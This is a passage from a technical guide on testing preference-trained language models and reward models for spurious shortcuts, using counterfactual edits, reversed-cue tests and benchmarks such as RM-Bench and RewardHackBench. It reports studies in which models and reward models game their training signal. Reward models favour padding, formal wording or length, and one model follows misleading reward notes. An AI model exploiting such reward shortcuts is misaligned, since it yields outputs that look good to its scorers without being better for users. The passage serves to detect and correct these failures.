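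|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% | 99.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 6.0% | 80.9% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 14.0% | 61.9% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The model in the last row gave option A the highest score on every question, with or without notes. Its 17.3% is therefore just the share of questions in which the marked wrong option was A, and is not evidence that the problem was fixed. The builder should first check that the scores respond to the question at all, because a choice that never changes provides no information about the cue.

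As in the hotel experiment, the cue is in the prompt and the model only has to name an option. The result is a strong reason to run the reversed test, but we can't infer much from it about how large the effect will be in an edited dataset.

### The same distinction in other words

Training on minimally edited examples was tried earlier in text classification. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of positive and negative film reviews without making unnecessary changes. The table compares classifiers trained on about 1,700 reviews and their revisions with classifiers trained on 3,400 unedited reviews.

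| Classifier | Training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Amazon product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear, based on word frequencies | unedited | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% |
| linear, based on word frequencies | unedited and revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% |
| BERT, an early pretrained model | unedited | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| BERT, an early pretrained model | unedited and revised | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

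In the unedited data, "horror" signaled a negative review and "romantic" a positive one. The crowdworkers had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data they appeared under both labels and lost their influence. The gain on Amazon reviews is better evidence than the gain on revised reviews, because nobody had edited the Amazon reviews.

BERT could also distinguish revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. This did little harm, because the crowdworkers, like the editor in MEDA, had made edits in both directions.

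Later results were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) covers natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding edited examples to the training data improved generalization no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and it sometimes made models less robust to difficult tests.

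Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose a text mentions two children eating pizza, and an editor makes a true statement about them false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model can fit both versions by comparing only the verbs. It then fails when "two children" is changed to "three children". The number matters just as much, but it was the same in the true and false versions, so training didn't teach the model to use it.

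They prove this for a linear classifier. In a simplified case, training on edited examples gives a larger error than training on ordinary ones if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal. They then sorted real edits by type and trained a classifier on one type at a time, using 1,400 examples each time. The columns show accuracy on three types of test edit.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed negation |
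|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |
| replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered it on negation by 14. A builder who tested only on insertions would have missed the drop. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest type of edit, lowered accuracy much less. On a second dataset of yes-or-no questions, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every type of edit, so training on narrow edits doesn't always reduce accuracy on other types. When Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a wider range of texts rose.

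Training on edited data also strengthened an old shortcut, treating negation words as a sign of contradiction. Crowdworkers had often produced contradictions by adding "not". On one set of examples where a negation word didn't signal a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

Preference training may weaken unedited features less than classifier training does. In a classifier's training data, an unedited feature appears once under each label, which pushes its weight towards zero. In a preference pair, the same feature cancels out, so in the simplified model of weighted features its weight stays where the reference model had it. The feature would then matter less in a DPO-trained model only relative to the edited features, whose weights have grown. A new reward model benefits less from this, because the layer that produces its scores starts without any useful weights to preserve.

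Research on preference pairs has mostly examined whether edited pairs weaken unwanted preferences, rather than Joshi and He's question of whether they also weaken wanted ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models relied less on all five biases tested after training on extra pairs in which a surface bias had been added to the rejected answer. A builder can test whether wanted preferences weaken too by leaving one type of edit out of training and using it only for testing. Training on several types of edit also helps. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) draws each rejected text from a mixture of small changes to the chosen one. For image captions, it makes the rejected texts with simple rules that produce 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

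A simpler test is to change the wording. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) paraphrases the answers and checks whether reward models still prefer the same ones. The paraphrases should come from a model that didn't edit the training pairs, because the editing model may reintroduce the same wording patterns.

If the training pairs always differ in the same place, the model needs a separate test for reliance on position. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) provides a template by inserting a false or harmful statement at varying points in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and pairing each damaged answer with the intact one. The content and the type of error stay the same, so a change in accuracy comes from the position or the length. If a model trained on pairs with changed endings does well only when the error is in the last sentence, it has learned to rely on the error's position as well as its content.

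### What the model writes

Testing a model on choosing between two finished texts can give different results from testing it on writing one. Jia and Wu trained one model on general instructions without any reward notes. When its choices were measured by the scores of the option letters, it picked A on nearly every question, but its written answers followed a misleading note 59.7% of the time.

The fourth test should compare the trained model's answers with the reference model's on prompts that the editor never saw. A rule-based checker, or readers who don't know which model wrote which answer, should score the intended behaviour. The test should also measure how often the cue appears in those answers. If correctness has risen by 5 points and the share of answers with a closing caveat has risen from 20% to 90%, the model has mostly learned to write caveats. A language-model judge that gives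 higher scores to answers with caveats would hide this.

Some test prompts should call for the opposite of the trained behaviour. For example, a therapist model trained to stop agreeing with wrong answers should still agree with right ones. If the test set contains only wrong answers, a model that has learned to always disagree can score as well as one that corrects carefully.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data containing spurious patterns, then scored the models' written answers. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, a related method that labels answers individually as good or bad. The tasks were school mathematics, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints such as a word limit. In each dataset, either 10% or 90% of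 the examples had a spurious pattern. In those examples, the correct answer might contain a date, for instance, or the result of a mathematics problem might lie between 1 and 5. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test questions, averaged over the three models, with 10% and then 90% of the training data affected.

| Task and pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics, certain words in correct answers | 55.1% to 56.7% | 77.5% to 78.1% | 80.2% to 80.7% |
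| mathematics, results only from 1 to 5 | 53.8% to 64.3% | 78.7% to 77.9% | 80.0% to 75.1% |
| documents, certain words in correct answers | 46.6% to 46.9% | 30.5% to 30.7% | 31.1% to 30.6% |
| documents, dates in correct answers | 39.9% to 42.3% | 31.1% to 30.2% | 30.4% to 31.7% |
| documents, answers only from late in the text | 43.9% to 32.0% | 30.5% to 30.1% | 30.2% to 29.0% |
| documents, correct answer always "no answer" | 46.5% to 10.8% | 30.9% to 28.4% | 30.7% to 20.0% |
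| instructions, only three words in the constraints | 38.5% to 32.9% | 40.1% to 37.1% | 38.4% to 39.9% |

On two further instruction tasks, supervised models scored zero and the others did little better. DPO and KTO scored clearly higher in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning scored higher on documents, except when 90% of the training answers were "no answer". DPO was the steadiest method, and its average never fell by more than 3 points.

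Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task and the kind of pattern. But DPO may have been steady because it changed the models very little. It made one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.000003, while supervised fine-tuning made three passes at 0.00002. Scores from before training would show how much DPO changed the models, but the results don't include them. In the experiments by Ko and colleagues described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.2% on similar mathematics problems without preference training. The 8-billion-parameter model that Shuieh and colleagues tested scored 79% to 80% after DPO.

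These tests also never reverse the pattern. A model that had learned to favor answers with dates could score normally on questions where dates don't matter, as Jia and Wu's models did once the reward notes were gone. The study therefore measures how much a spurious pattern harms ordinary performance, but not how far the models would follow it.

The fifth test can use the same written answers. A few runaway answers can account for a whole change in average length, so the builder should also report the median length and the share of answers that reach the length limit. The report should also include the share of repeated four-word sequences and the log-probability of good reference answers. To check unrelated abilities, the builder needs at least one test each of knowledge, reasoning and refusals, since training a model to refuse can make it refuse less often. Running all these tests on a second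 model, trained with the cue balanced out, would show which changes come from the cue and which from preference training in general.

### Testing reward models with controlled edits

A builder can also change one property of an answer and measure the effect on a reward model's score. *RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, automates this. A language model compares two scored answers and proposes a behaviour that might explain the difference in score, such as more formal wording. An editor then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

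Plausible explanations often fail this test. GPT-4o's proposed explanations passed both halves of it 35% to 38% of the time across three reward models. Explainers trained on the results of earlier edits reached 38% to 48%. A builder who suspects a shortcut after reading a few scores should therefore try the edit before acting on the suspicion.

The researchers identified six likely shortcuts from 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They include padding, restating the question, adding related topics the user didn't ask about, and sounding more definite than the evidence allows. In one of their examples, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". The two sentences have the same content, so a large difference in score would have to come from the style.

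They then inserted these behaviours into rejected answers and trained the reward models further. RM-Mistral-7B's score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so less than a third of the gain came from targeting the shortcuts. Targeting mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where the targeted data raised the score from 69.0% to 74.5% and ordinary data raised it to 70.1%. The strongest of the three reward models gained about one percentage point on each test.

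Public benchmarks apply the same idea to known cues. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with three better and three worse answers, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) explains that the better and worse answers each come in three versions, which are concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings. Each better answer is compared with each worse one, giving nine comparisons per prompt. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how these form three levels of difficulty. In the hard comparisons, the worse answer is more elaborate than the better one, so these comparisons serve as a reversed-cue test.

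The easy and hard scores can be far apart. Liu and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used reward model, got 89.0% of the easy comparisons right and 46.6% of the hard ones, for an overall score of 70.1%. Its successor does much better. The table gives June 2026 scores from *Skill-RM* (2026), which also introduces a language-model judge of that name.

| Reward model or judge | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
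|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 75.4 | 76.5 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 78.2 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 84.2 | 82.9 | 85.2 |

On most of RewardBench 2, the model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. JudgeBench has 620 pairs that test factual and logical correctness. The RM-Bench score is the average of three equally large levels, so a model that scores 92.8% must get at least 78.4% on the hard level, even with perfect scores on the other two. Length and Markdown no longer mislead the best reward models very often.

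That progress doesn't necessarily carry over to a new dataset. RM-Bench varies length and formatting because its builders knew these were common shortcuts. A reward model trained on pairs in which the editor always deleted a greeting from the better answer could score well on RM-Bench and still prefer any answer without a greeting. To detect this, the dataset's builder has to put the greeting back into the better answer and score the pair again.
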